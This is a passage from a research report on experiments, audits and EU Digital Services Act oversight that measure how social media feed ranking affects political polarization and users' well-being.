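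The results are even harder to interpret because people switch to other apps. Participants who left Facebook or Instagram in 2020 spent some of the time they saved on TikTok and YouTube, which also have ranked feeds. If all these feeds were equally harmful, replacing one with another would have no effect, and an experiment could make harmful ranking look harmless. To isolate the effect of ranking, researchers have to keep people on the same platform and change only what the feed shows them.

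## Experiments that change what the feed shows

Researchers can change a feed while people keep using the platform. They can work with the company to alter the ranking for users who agree to take part, or they can alter what a user's browser displays without involving the company. Researchers have used both methods in large randomized experiments. Most were about politics, but some also measured well-being.

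### Meta's election experiments of 2020

The collaboration that ran the 2020 deactivation experiment also tested three changes to the feed around that year's US presidential election, each lasting about three months. Meta agreed that it could reject the academics' designs only for legal, privacy or feasibility reasons, according to *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023), an article from Princeton University's school of public affairs.

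Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, replaced the usual ranking with a chronological feed for some of about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users. A related experiment removed all reshared posts from some Facebook users' feeds. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, moved posts down the feed if they came from "like-minded" sources, meaning friends, pages and groups that Facebook's software classified as sharing the user's political leaning.

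| Change | What happened on the platform | Effect on polarization |
|---|---|---|
| Chronological feed | Much less time spent; more political and untrustworthy content; less uncivil content on Facebook | None detected |
| No reshared posts | Less political news, including from untrustworthy sources; fewer clicks and reactions | None detected |
| Fewer like-minded sources | Their share of views was 36.2%, against 53.7% in the control group; less uncivil content | None detected |

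Removing reshared posts also left people knowing less about the news. Guess told Princeton that more reshared content comes from trustworthy sources than from untrustworthy ones, so removing all of it took more information than misinformation out of users' feeds.

The experiment on like-minded sources did little to expose people to sources from the other political side. Most of the posts that replaced like-minded ones came from sources with no clear leaning. Political content was also a small part of what people saw, at 6.9% of views for the median American user. Participants saw fewer like-minded posts but became more likely to engage with the ones they did see.

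Nyhan and colleagues detected no effects on their eight measures of political attitudes, but they could rule out only effects of 0.12 standard deviations (SD) or more. They could have missed an effect of 0.03 SD, and later experiments suggest that effects of roughly that size are to be expected.

The experiments also changed the feeds of a few thousand people while everyone else's stayed the same. As Milli and colleagues point out, they therefore can't show how ranking affects attitudes by rewarding certain kinds of posts, because politicians and publishers had no reason to write differently for so few readers. Tech Policy Press' *What can we learn from the first studies* argues that the results still show the power of ranking, since each change altered how much divisive content people saw.

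### Research by permission

The control groups received Facebook's ordinary ranked feed, but Meta introduced dozens of emergency measures around the election to limit misinformation. In 2024, Chhandak Bagchi, Przemyslaw Grabowicz and colleagues argued in the journal *Science* that these measures had affected the comparison with the chronological feed. If the measures temporarily reduced untrustworthy content in the ranked feed, the finding that a chronological feed contains more of it might not hold in an ordinary month.

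Replacing Facebook's emergency-period ranking with a chronological feed made no detectable difference to users' attitudes. The usual ranking might have been more polarizing, but no experiment from that period can show whether it was.

Michael Wagner, a University of Wisconsin–Madison professor who observed the project independently, considered the research rigorous but not a model for future work. In his view, the academics were independent only by Meta's permission. They relied on the company for data, engineering and knowledge of how its systems worked.

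Even when researchers work without the company, the platform can change its algorithm during the study, and they may never find out.

### Turning X's ranking on and off

X lets users choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one, so researchers can run an experiment by paying people to stay on one of them. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) did this for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023, randomly assigning 4,965 American users to a feed. Before the experiment, 76% had been using the ranked feed and 24% the chronological one, so the study could measure the effects of turning ranking off and of turning it on.

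Switching people from a chronological feed to a ranked one made their views on policy and current events more conservative, by 0.12 SD on a combined index. For example, 25.2% of them considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no significant effect on political attitudes. Neither switch significantly changed affective polarization or party loyalty.

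The researchers attribute the difference to what users did while ranking was on. X's algorithm showed them more posts by conservative activists, and some users began to follow those accounts. A chronological feed still shows posts from every account a user follows, so turning ranking off doesn't undo its earlier effects. This could also help explain why Meta's participants changed so little when they lost the ranked feed, since most had presumably used it for years.

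That explanation is plausible but not certain. Only about 1,200 participants started on the chronological feed, and they had chosen it themselves. They may have reacted differently to ranking because they differed from the other participants in ways that the researchers' adjustments for age, education and other characteristics could not account for.

Gauthier and colleagues also asked about well-being and found no significant effect. Their figures imply that moving from the ranked feed to the chronological one changed average well-being by between −0.05 and 0.03 SD (95% confidence interval). Because participants stayed on X, the result reflects the feed and not the rest of the service. At least on X in 2023, seven weeks of a chronological feed had little effect on people's average well-being.

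### Re-ranking posts in the browser

A chronological feed changes everything about the order of posts at once. Researchers can test a more specific idea, without needing the platform's agreement or knowledge, by using a browser extension, a small program that participants install. When a participant opens the platform's website, the extension intercepts the posts before they appear and sends them to the researchers' server, where software scores them and returns them in a new order.

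In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used this method on X during the 2024 presidential campaign. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, such as hostility towards the other party, support for partisan violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. A post that expressed at least four counted as hostile. Such posts made up about a tenth of what participants saw before the experiment.

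The 1,256 participants used X normally for three days. For the next seven days, the extension moved hostile posts far down one group's feed and added more of them to another's. Each group had its own control group. Afterwards, participants rated supporters of the other party on the feeling thermometer.

| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Change in exposure | −91.2% | +23.1% |
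| Warmth towards the other party | +2.11 degrees | −2.48 degrees |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.15 to 4.06 | −4.79 to −0.17 |
| Anger while reading, out of 100 | −5.05 | +5.13 |
| Sadness while reading, out of 100 | −3.68 | +4.38 |

Piccardi and colleagues compare the changes in warmth to about three years of the long-term rise in American polarization. Both experiments moved feelings in the expected direction, which is good evidence that this kind of content affects how people feel about their opponents. The size of the effect is much less certain, because each interval runs from almost nothing to more than four degrees. It would also be surprising if adding 23% more hostile posts really had as large an effect as removing 91% of them.

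The effect on mood was brief. Participants reported less anger and sadness in short surveys inside the feed, but the emotions they later reported for the whole week did not differ significantly from the control group's. The experiment included only people whose feeds were at least 5% political.

The first version of the paper reported no significant change in engagement. According to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, the version published in *Science* found that people shown fewer hostile posts spent less time on X and gave fewer likes. ScienceBlog adds that they engaged at slightly higher rates with the posts they saw. A platform that judged the change to the feed by time spent would probably have rejected it.

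### Five new rankings on three platforms

A ten-day experiment on one platform can't show whether effects last or whether other ways of reducing hostility work better. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that addressed both questions. The organizers held a competition for ranking algorithms that might improve relations between political groups, and a panel of academics judged the entries. The organizers tested three winners and two algorithms they chose themselves. Those two were built on classifiers from Google's Jigsaw unit, which helped fund the tests of them.

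A browser extension applied the algorithms to Facebook, X and Reddit at the same time. Between September 2024 and February 2025, each of the 9,386 participants received either one of the five algorithms or the platforms' own rankings. The control group's feeds passed through the same server with the same delay, so slower loading could not explain any difference between the groups.

Asterisks in the table mark results that are statistically significant at the 5% level. A fall in polarization is an improvement, while a fall in experience or well-being means people reported being worse off.

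| Algorithm | What it did | Polarization (SD) | Experience (SD) | Well-being (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Raised posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.006 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and lowered insults, threats and moral outrage | −0.042* | −0.016 | +0.003 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defied expectations, such as a Democrat rejecting a liberal policy | −0.020 | −0.064* | +0.013 |
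| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones likely to interest both Democrats and Republicans | −0.011 | −0.010 | −0.013 |
| Add News | Added stories on the user's usual topics from 95 reliable news outlets | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.016 |
| All five together | | −0.027* | −0.038* | −0.003 |

### Less polarization, with some doubts

The polarization index combined the feeling thermometer with questions about how comfortable people were having friends in each party. On the thermometer alone, the average gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other party was about 40 degrees, and the algorithms reduced it by about 1.5 degrees. This reduction narrowly missed statistical significance, but the result for the whole index was significant.

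The gap shrank partly because people felt slightly less warmly towards their own party. That counts as less polarization, but few people would call it better relations between groups. Participants did report slightly more trust in people generally. The algorithms had no detectable effect on empathy for the other party or on support for political violence.

A result this small could be due to chance. If the algorithms had no effect, a difference at least this large would still appear in about 2% of such experiments. The researchers had registered ten main outcomes in advance, and a strict correction for ten tests would require that figure to be below 0.5%.

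All five algorithms moved polarization in the same direction, which is somewhat reassuring, but they shared a control group. If that group happened to become more polarized for unrelated reasons, all five algorithms would appear to reduce polarization.

### What users and platforms gave up

Participants reported a slightly worse experience of the platforms on the Neely index, which covers learning, connection and harmful content. Most of the decline came from two algorithms, Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Add News also had the largest estimated effect on polarization, so an overseer who looked only at polarization might have chosen the algorithm that gave users the worst reported experience. Stray and colleagues suggest that news can be upsetting and that the algorithms may have removed posts people valued. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without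 Reducing Engagement* adds that the team had no real opportunity to test the algorithms with users first. Raising constructive posts while lowering toxic ones looks more promising, because it reduced polarization without significantly worsening users' experience.

Time on X rose by 0.32 minutes a day, while time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes and time on Reddit by 0.20. The researchers don't know why X was different. They conclude that a platform can sometimes do more good without losing engagement, because its current ranking may not be the best for either purpose.

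Participants spent only about three minutes a day on X in the browser, so a small increase in time amounted to about 11%. The fall on Facebook was about 7%, a large loss in an industry where engineers have pursued gains of 0.2%.

There is also some doubt about which algorithms these figures describe. The figures for X and Reddit are identical to the paper's separate results for the two Jigsaw-based algorithms alone, and those for Facebook are almost identical. This may result from how the statistical model handled the algorithms' different starting dates. The five algorithms' separate estimates for X average only 0.13 minutes, because Diverse Approval reduced time there by half a minute.

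### What the null result on well-being rules out

The experiment measured well-being with five questions from the World Health Organization, such as how often in the past two weeks people had felt "calm and relaxed" or woken up feeling rested. With all five algorithms combined, the estimated effect was −0.003 standard deviations, and the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.040 to +0.034.

The algorithms are therefore unlikely to have raised average well-being by more than 0.034 SD or lowered it by more than 0.040 SD. Leaving Facebook for six weeks in 2020 improved people's emotional state by 0.060 SD. The questions differed, but the algorithms probably helped less on average than leaving Facebook did.

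This finding applies to limited exposure to the algorithms. The extension worked only in Chrome on a computer, where participants spent an average of about eight and a half minutes a day on the three platforms. About half said they used social media for more than 90 minutes a day. Most of that time must have been on phones or other services, where their feeds stayed the same.

If the extension reached a fifth of a typical participant's social media use, and effects grow in proportion to exposure, re-ranking everything would have five times the effect, and the interval would stretch from −0.20 to +0.17 SD. That range includes effects larger than those of leaving Facebook. The experiment is good evidence that changing a small part of people's feeds did little for their well-being, but much weaker evidence about what would happen if a platform changed the whole feed for everyone.

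The algorithms' designers were also trying to improve political relations or knowledge of the news. A ranking designed to help people sleep might affect well-being more.

### The cost of working without a platform

More than 250,000 people started the screening survey. The numbers then fell quickly:

| Stage | People |
|---|---|
| Installed the extension | 17,095 |
| Completed the first survey and kept the extension for at least a week | 9,386 |
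| Answered the survey before the election | 5,700 |
| Answered the final survey in January | 3,739 |

The plan registered before the experiment in *Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, 2024) had allowed for as many as 12,000 participants at the end. Many participants seem to have misunderstood when they would be paid, and some removed the extension almost immediately.

People left the treatment and control groups at similar rates, so dropout probably didn't create the differences between them. But it made the estimates less precise, and those who stayed may not resemble most users. Someone who keeps a research extension for five months in return for about $10 may be unusually patient, or may hardly notice what is in their feed.

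The project cost almost $1 million, including more than $400,000 for software, according to the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *Experiment Launched! Project Midpoint Update*. Recruiting and paying each participant cost $60 to $65. The team expects future experiments could cost half as much per person, partly because other researchers can reuse the software. It has also built a prototype for Android phones. Some members are developing ranking tools for Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build feeds for its users, which would let them test an algorithm on both phones and computers.

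### How many people a small effect requires

Experiments need many participants because small effects are easily lost among the large differences between people. The formula for A/B tests, 15.7/d² people in each group, comes from 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d², where d is the effect size in standard deviations (SD). The value 1.96 sets the usual threshold for statistical significance, and 0.84 gives the study 80% statistical power, which is its chance of crossing that threshold if the effect is real. For an effect of 0.03 SD, the formula gives about 17,400 people per group, or 34,800 in all. At $60 to $65 each, recruiting them would cost about $2.2 million, even if nobody dropped out.

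The Challenge had far fewer people but could still detect a difference of about this size, because it surveyed them before and after the change. Most of the variation in how people feel about the parties existed before the experiment, and subtracting each person's earlier answer removes much of it. If the two answers correlate at 0.9, the number of people needed falls by 80%, to about 3,500 per group.

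Even with this advantage, the experiment had limited power. If the true effect on polarization was 0.027 SD, the experiment had only about a 60% chance of detecting it. The estimates for well-being were less precise, so an effect had to be at least 0.053 SD for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

Platforms have no such shortage of participants. Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about its 2018 ranking change, more than ten times as many as the Challenge enrolled. A company could test five algorithms for a year, on phones as well as computers, without installing anything on users' devices.

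### When small effects matter

An effect of 0.03 SD is far too small for a person to notice, but it can change the number of people in serious difficulty. Suppose scores on a measure of distress follow a bell curve and 5% of people score above the level at which they need help. If everyone's score rises by 0.03 SD, the share above that level becomes about 5.3%. Among a billion users, that adds roughly 3 million people to the original 50 million.

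The same arithmetic applies to the uncertainty around a null result. If 5% of people start below a cut-off for well-being, a loss of 0.040 SD would put about 4 million more per billion below it, while a gain of 0.034 SD would lift more than 3 million above it. The Challenge's result is compatible with either, so an overseer responsible for a billion people can't be reassured by a finding of "no significant effect" in a study of several thousand.

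These figures assume that everyone's score changes by the same amount, but the people most affected might all be far from the cut-off or all close to it. An overseer worried about severe distress should therefore measure how many people are severely distressed, as well as the average score.

Small estimates are also easy to produce by mistake. If the people who answer the last survey differ slightly between groups, that bias could account for the whole measured effect of a ranking change. Multiplying a biased estimate by a billion users gives a large but meaningless total. A small effect therefore needs to appear in several independent experiments before anyone relies on it.

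The duration of an intervention also matters. Stray and colleagues cite a review of other ways to reduce polarization, most of them brief exercises, which found an average improvement of 5.4 degrees on the feeling thermometer. That is more than three times the Challenge's effect, but the benefit of such exercises tends to fade, whereas a platform can keep a new ranking in place indefinitely. The researchers also expect a new ranking to have larger effects if a whole platform adopts it, because users would share hostile material less often and publishers would adapt to what it promotes. Publishers did adapt when Facebook changed its ranking in 2018, though not always as the designers hoped.

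Comparisons with the long-term trend can make such effects sound more important than they are. The Challenge's 1.5-degree effect equals about two and a half years of the average rise in American polarization, but the algorithms did not undo whatever caused that rise. Participants still rated their own party about 39 degrees above the other. Some political scientists also doubt that colder feelings towards the other party much increase support for violence or undemocratic behaviour.

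If a platform can reduce insults in the feed at little expense and users don't mind, even 0.04 SD less polarization may justify the change. Adding news had a similar estimated benefit but made people's experience worse, so it is harder to justify. A platform that adopted either change would need to keep measuring both polarization and users' experience, with far more people than outside researchers can afford to recruit.

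## Outside audits and researchers' access to data

Researchers can also record what a feed shows without changing it. They can set up test accounts that imitate users, ask real users to donate their viewing histories, or get data from the platform. These methods measure exposure, meaning what the system shows people. Researchers need other evidence as well to learn how that material affects someone's well-being.

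### Test accounts that imitate someone in distress

In a test-account audit, researchers create new accounts, give each a fixed pattern of behaviour and compare the resulting feeds. Because they control what the accounts do, they can attribute consistent differences between the feeds to how the system responds to that behaviour.

Jamie, Ghasemian and Hosseinmardi (2026), in *Seeking Help, Facing Harm*, studied mental health videos in TikTok's "For You" feed. They ran 30 new accounts for a week in January 2026. On the first day, half of the accounts searched for phrases that express distress, such as "I feel depressed and lonely", and the other half for phrases that seek help, such as "depression help". Each account watched 14 videos after its searches.

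The accounts then scrolled through 40 recommended videos a day. During roughly the first seven seconds of each video, a language model classified whether it was about mental health. Some accounts then watched the mental health videos for another 25 seconds and skipped the rest, others did the reverse, and a third group watched every video for only six to eight seconds.

| Behaviour | Mental health share of the feed | Videos out of 40 |
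|---|---|---|
| Watched mental health videos for longer | About 45% | 18 |
| Watched everything briefly | 16–20% | 6 to 8 |
| Skipped mental health videos | 11–13% | 4 to 5 |

The wording of the search had little effect on how many of these videos an account received, but it affected the mix. Accounts that watched mental health videos for longer received more supportive videos than potentially harmful ones if they had searched for help, and the reverse if they had expressed distress. Every group received some potentially harmful videos. The most common kinds encouraged self-diagnosis or "toxic positivity", but some concerned suicide or self-harm.

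The differences in the table are large enough to be good evidence that watching such videos for longer brings more of them. The amount of harmful content is less certain. When the researchers compared the model's labels with one person's on 100 videos, the model scored only 65% for detecting harmful ones, on a measure that penalizes both missed videos and false alarms.

Jamie and colleagues also conclude that a single search has a lasting effect on the feed, even if the user then avoids the subject. Their design can't establish this, because every account made a search, leaving no baseline for how many mental health videos TikTok shows a new user anyway. Even the accounts that skipped these videos watched each one for about seven seconds, which TikTok may have treated as interest.

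The same gap makes it hard to measure amplification, which means showing more of something than a comparison feed would. On Twitter, Milli and colleagues could use the chronological feed as the comparison. In Europe, auditors could use the non-personalized feed that the DSA requires the largest platforms to offer.

### Why test accounts can exaggerate

A test account that watches everything on one subject and skips everything else shows an unusually strong preference. Someone who worries about their weight probably also watches football and cookery videos, and sometimes scrolls past a dieting video. Suppose they finish 60% of dieting videos and 40% of other videos. A test account that finishes every dieting video and no others gives the system a much clearer signal, so its feed will probably become much narrower than theirs.

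Some audits deliberately look for the worst case. *AutoLike* (2025) describes software that learns which actions most efficiently push a feed towards a chosen topic and mood, such as sad videos about mental health. Such an audit can show how extreme a feed can become, but not how many people have one like it. The paper also cites an analysis of real users' data in which 30% to 50% of TikTok's recommendations were personalized, so much of what those users saw did not depend on their own behaviour.

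Test accounts can also understate what happens to heavy users. Jamie and colleagues' test accounts each received about 290 videos over the week, fewer than many people receive in a day. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) reports that earlier audits were hard to reproduce and that their results held only for a short time.

Researchers can use donated viewing histories to check for both errors. They could collect histories from people who had searched for help with depression and count how many had feeds in which 45% of the videos were about mental health. From that count, they could tell whether the test accounts represent a sizeable group, such as one in twenty of these people, or a rare extreme, such as one in ten thousand. They could also program new test accounts to copy the mixed viewing habits in the donated histories.

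### Viewing histories donated by real users

European data protection law entitles people to a copy of the data that a company holds about them, and TikTok users can request theirs in the app. The file includes a link to each video the app showed them. Researchers use the links to look up the videos' hashtags, then combine this information with each user's survey answers.

*Does TikTok contribute to eating disorders?* (Griffiths, Harris and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1.03 million videos that TikTok delivered in one month to 42 people with eating disorders and 49 without, or about 380 videos per person per day. According to the main results quoted in *How Social Media Targets Women With Eating Disorders*, the feeds of people with eating disorders contained 335% more dieting videos, 146% more videos about appearance and 142% more exercise videos than the feeds of people without.

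These participants were only slightly more likely than the others to "like" dieting videos or actively engage with them in other ways. In their review *TikTok and Eating Disorders*, Griffiths, Hondrogiannis and Brittain (2026) suggest that the system was responding to passive signals such as viewing time. If so, a patient who never likes a dieting video could still end up with a feed full of them just by pausing to look. The two groups used TikTok about equally, so measuring screen time would have missed the difference between their feeds.

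The feeds belonged to real people, so artificial behaviour can't explain the result. But the study doesn't show whether the videos made anyone ill, because people who are already ill may watch more of them. The files also don't show what the same people would have seen under another ranking.

Griffiths, Martyn and colleagues (2026), in *Blurring the Boundaries*, looked more closely at donated data from 42 people with eating disorders. Participants who received more videos with recovery hashtags also received many more with hashtags that promote eating disorders. The correlation was 0.91, or 0.81 after the researchers adjusted for the total number of videos each person received. This fits the finding from test accounts that supportive and harmful videos arrive together. Hashtags are an imperfect guide, however, because half of the 250 posts with recovery hashtags that the researchers examined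 contained material that could encourage an eating disorder.

The researchers found no evidence that people who received more recovery videos had milder or more severe symptoms. With only 42 participants, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a simple correlation of about 0.42, so it provides little evidence about smaller effects. A larger study that surveyed the same donors repeatedly could show whether changes in the feed come before changes in symptoms. To establish cause, researchers would still need to change some people's feeds at random.

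Recruiting data donors is difficult. *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025) describes inviting 1,590 people to donate their TikTok data. Only 430 signed up, and 203 of those then dropped out, probably because of privacy concerns. That left at most 14% of the people invited, and those with the most distressing histories may have been the least willing to share them. The file TikTok provides also covers only the past 180 days, and researchers can't examine videos that have since disappeared.

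### What the platforms' research tools leave out

For years, researchers could collect public posts through an application programming interface (API), which lets a program request data from a platform. Twitter withdrew free access for academics in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for tracking public posts, in 2024. Boutopoulou (2026) argues in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* that these closures came as demand for independent evidence was growing.

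Article 40 of the DSA requires the largest platforms to give researchers access to data. One part, in force since 2023, covers public data, which researchers request directly from the company. Bruns reports that, among tracked requests, X rejected about three-quarters and TikTok approved about three-quarters. The European Commission has fined X over researchers' access and reached preliminary findings against TikTok and Meta.

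Approved researchers usually work with a research API, which can show how widely public posts spread across a whole platform. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, tested how complete these APIs are. They recorded more than 4,000 posts recommended to two test accounts, one on TikTok before the 2025 German election and one on Instagram around the 2024 US election, and then looked for the same posts through the research APIs. They retrieved about 75% of the TikTok posts and 50% of the Instagram posts.

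Most of the Instagram loss came from a rule that limited full access to accounts with at least 25,000 followers. Meta has since lowered the threshold to 100, which would exclude only about 2.5% of the posts in this sample. The test covered two accounts with political interests, so the percentages may differ for other kinds of feed.

Both APIs also exclude live streams and Instagram's short-lived "Stories". Posts disappear from the data when users delete them or platforms remove them. By early March 2025, 23% of the TikTok posts were no longer available, as were 46% of political posts. If harmful videos disappear faster than others, a researcher who collects data a month later will underestimate how many people saw them.

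The APIs also omit much of the information that accompanies each post. For one Instagram post, the browser received 236 data fields, but the API supplied only 100. Some of the missing fields appeared to record warnings or reduced distribution. A researcher studying videos about self-harm would therefore struggle to tell whether Instagram had tried to limit their spread.

### Applying for data that isn't public

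Another part of Article 40 lets "vetted researchers" request data that isn't public. The Commission adopted the detailed rules in July 2025 and opened an application portal that October. The process runs as follows:

1. Researchers apply to the regulator in their own country or in the country where the platform has its European base.
2. The regulator in the platform's country decides. For 15 of the 25 services covered in 2025, this was Ireland's media regulator, according to Coimisiún na Meán's *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025).
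3. If it approves the application, it sends the platform a formal "reasoned request" for the data.
4. The platform can appeal or ask for changes, which may lead to mediation.
5. Once the parties agree terms, the researchers get access. The legal news site Mondaq notes that they can lose it again if they break those terms.

By 19 May 2026, regulators had received 49 applications from researchers for access to data, on subjects including illegal content, advertising transparency and AI features, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Regulators had approved none as of 16 September, according to Bruns's *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026), which cites a talk by the social media researcher Katrin Weller.

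Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe one refusal in *If at first you don't succeed*. Their team of three, from two Dutch universities, wanted TikTok data on paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election, including posts that users had reported and the company's internal moderation guidelines. They applied on the day the portal opened. About 80 working days later they received the Irish decision, which found that they had failed five of the seven criteria.

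| What applicants must show | Problem with the application |
|---|---|
| They belong to a research organization | They had not proved it |
| They are independent of commercial interests | They had not explained this fully |
| They have disclosed their funding | None reported |
| They can keep the data secure and confidential | They had not given enough proof |
| They need the data and time periods requested | They had not justified them enough |
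| They will study systemic risks in the EU | None reported |
| They will publish the results free of charge | They had not explained what they could publish without exposing personal data |

The researchers worked full-time at their universities, but their proof of this was not in an official language of the Irish authority. They accept part of the blame, and applied before regulators had published much of their guidance. They now advise researchers to treat the application as a legal procedure and to involve their university's lawyers and data security staff from the start. Small research groups may struggle to meet these demands, though one early refusal doesn't show that the system can't work.

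Applicants also have to specify data they have never seen, and *Puppets or partners?* (2026) warns that researchers may not know enough about a platform's records to describe what they need. Platforms must publish catalogues of their data to help applicants, but Weller called the existing ones superficial.

The most useful records for questions about well-being would probably be the results of A/B tests and user surveys. Researchers asked for access to data on A/B tests while the EU was drawing up the rules. Unlike test accounts and donated histories, this data could show what happened to similar people under different rankings, though only for the outcomes the company measured.

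### Privacy, security and gaming

Platforms have argued that their data are highly sensitive and that researchers might handle them carelessly. The risk is real, as the Cambridge Analytica scandal showed when a researcher passed data on millions of Facebook users to a political consultancy. A viewing history can reveal a person's illness or sexuality even without a name attached. Researchers reply that the same companies regularly sell data.

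The vetting process addresses some of these concerns. Researchers must disclose conflicts of interest and explain how they will protect the data. University data protection officers also help oversee the work, according to *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025). For the most sensitive records, Mozilla proposes "clean rooms", secure systems that researchers can't take data out of without a privacy review.

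TikTok requires researchers to refresh their data at least every 30 days and delete anything no longer available through its API. This protects a teenager who deletes a video she regrets posting about her diet, but it also erases evidence of what other teenagers saw. If the rules allowed it, researchers could keep a count of deleted videos by topic without keeping the videos themselves.

Platforms can also object that detailed knowledge of a ranking system helps spammers game it. This is a stronger argument against publishing the details than against showing them to a few vetted researchers under confidentiality rules. Secrecy also offers limited protection, since political parties worked out what Facebook's 2018 ranking rewarded without seeing its weights.

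Researchers who work without a platform's permission avoid its application process, but according to Mozilla, the company may take legal action against those who use test accounts or automated collection. Research on donated histories can carry the same risk. Griffiths, Martyn and colleagues looked up the videos in their participants' files with software that changed its internet address and imitated human timing to get past TikTok's defences. Mozilla wants the law to protect public-interest research that follows ethical and data protection rules, so that a platform can't block a study by threatening to sue.

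## Risk assessments and enforcement under the EU Digital Services Act

The European Commission, the EU's executive, can demand internal records that outside researchers struggle to get, and it can fine a company that doesn't deal with the risks its feed creates. Under the DSA, however, the company judges its own feed first, and the Commission then decides whether it did so properly.

### The yearly cycle

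The strictest duties apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires their providers to assess "systemic risks" at least once a year, and before launching any feature likely to affect those risks critically. *Measuring Risk* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026) lists four groups of risks: illegal content, fundamental rights, elections and public debate, and public health and minors. The last group includes harm to people's physical and mental well-being. Providers must consider how their recommender systems influence each risk.

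Article 35 requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks. Under Article 37, an independent firm audits the company's compliance at least once a year. Under Article 42, the company publishes its assessment, its measures and the audit report within three months of receiving the audit.

| Step | Who judges | What they judge |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment (Article 34) | The company | Which risks its service creates and how serious they are |
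| Mitigation (Article 35) | The company | Which measures would reduce them |
| Audit (Article 37) | A firm that the company hires and pays | Whether the company met its obligations |
| Publication (Article 42) | Researchers, campaigners and the public | Whether the published account is convincing |
| Enforcement | The Commission | Whether the company broke the law |

The Commission shares supervision with national regulators. They coordinate through a joint board (European Board for Digital Services, *Report on systemic risks and mitigations*, 2026).

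An auditor's opinion can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. Unless it is fully positive, the auditor recommends changes, and the company has a month to set out how it will make them or why it won't. Financial auditors can check accounts against detailed standards, but no comparable standard exists for well-being. An audit firm can check that a platform consulted the experts it named and switched on the safeguard it promised. But judging whether the safeguard is effective requires deciding how much harm is acceptable, and the law sets no threshold. A positive opinion may therefore mean only that the company followed a reasonable process.

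Companies may remove confidential information from the published versions of their reports, along with details that could weaken security or harm users. They must send the full versions to regulators, so the Commission may have evidence that is missing from the public reports.

### What TikTok and Meta reported in 2025

Chapman and Steinberg compared the 2025 assessments of TikTok, Facebook and Instagram. Meta sorts its risks into 22 "problem areas" that match how it organizes its staff. It treats well-being as a concern in several of these areas and describes recommender systems as an "influencing factor". TikTok has a category called "Online Engagement Risks", which covers using the platform for too long, social comparison, dangerous challenges and repeated exposure to similar videos. Both companies still concentrate on harmful content that users post and say much less about the design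 of the feed.

TikTok calls repeated exposure to similar content "Concentrated Content". *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) reports that the company accepts this exposure may harm well-being even if every video follows the rules. TikTok's main safeguard is "dispersion", which means avoiding runs of similar recommendations on certain themes, such as extreme dieting or mental health.

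The assessments contain some statistics, but few that could show whether a safeguard works:

| Published figure | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| 2,619,937 TikTok users in the EU had filtered out hashtags or keywords by March 2025 | Whether they then saw less of what they had rejected |
| TikTok removed 20,766 videos under its suicide and self-harm policy after user reports, from July 2024 to March 2025 | How often people receive permitted videos on the same subjects |
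| Facebook removed 6.8 million items under its suicide, self-injury and eating disorder policy in early 2025, and found 98.9% of them proactively | How many such items it missed |

Chapman and Steinberg consider figures like these impossible to interpret. Heavy use of keyword filters could mean that the filters work well or that millions of people dislike their feeds. The 98.9% is easy to misread as a success rate. Suppose a platform contains 200 harmful posts. Its software finds 99, a user reports one more, and the platform removes all 100. The platform has found 99% of the removed posts proactively, but half of the harmful posts remain.

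TikTok's risk ratings are also hard to check. It rates the severity of online engagement risks as "Medium-High" and their probability as "Likely", and concludes that its safeguards reduce the overall risk from "Medium-High" to "Medium". Isola points out that one set of ratings covers the whole category. If TikTok became much better at removing dangerous challenges but did nothing about repeated dieting videos, the category's rating could still improve.

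The evidence for the "Medium" rating includes removals of videos that break the rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. Dispersion applies to videos that TikTok allows, so the number of removals can't show whether dispersion works. TikTok doesn't say how much repetition it tolerates, only that it "adjusts risk tolerance based on the latest information". A more relevant figure would be the share of users who receive, say, five or more videos on the same sensitive theme in an hour, with and without dispersion.

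TikTok may have been able to make that comparison. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, cites a Bloomberg report on an internal review, according to which TikTok had withheld design changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects from a control group of about 10% of its users. That group included a 16-year-old who took his own life in 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. This doesn't prove that the videos caused his death, but the case exposes an ethical problem with testing safeguards this way, because the control group goes without them during the test.

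### Criticism of the assessments

Chapman and Steinberg write that the first two years of assessments contained no metrics for judging effectiveness, although the companies could have supplied them. Documents from American lawsuits show, for example, that TikTok tracked the share of people who used its screen-time breaks (about 1.5%). Some of those documents are old, and many cover only American users, but they show that TikTok can measure such things.

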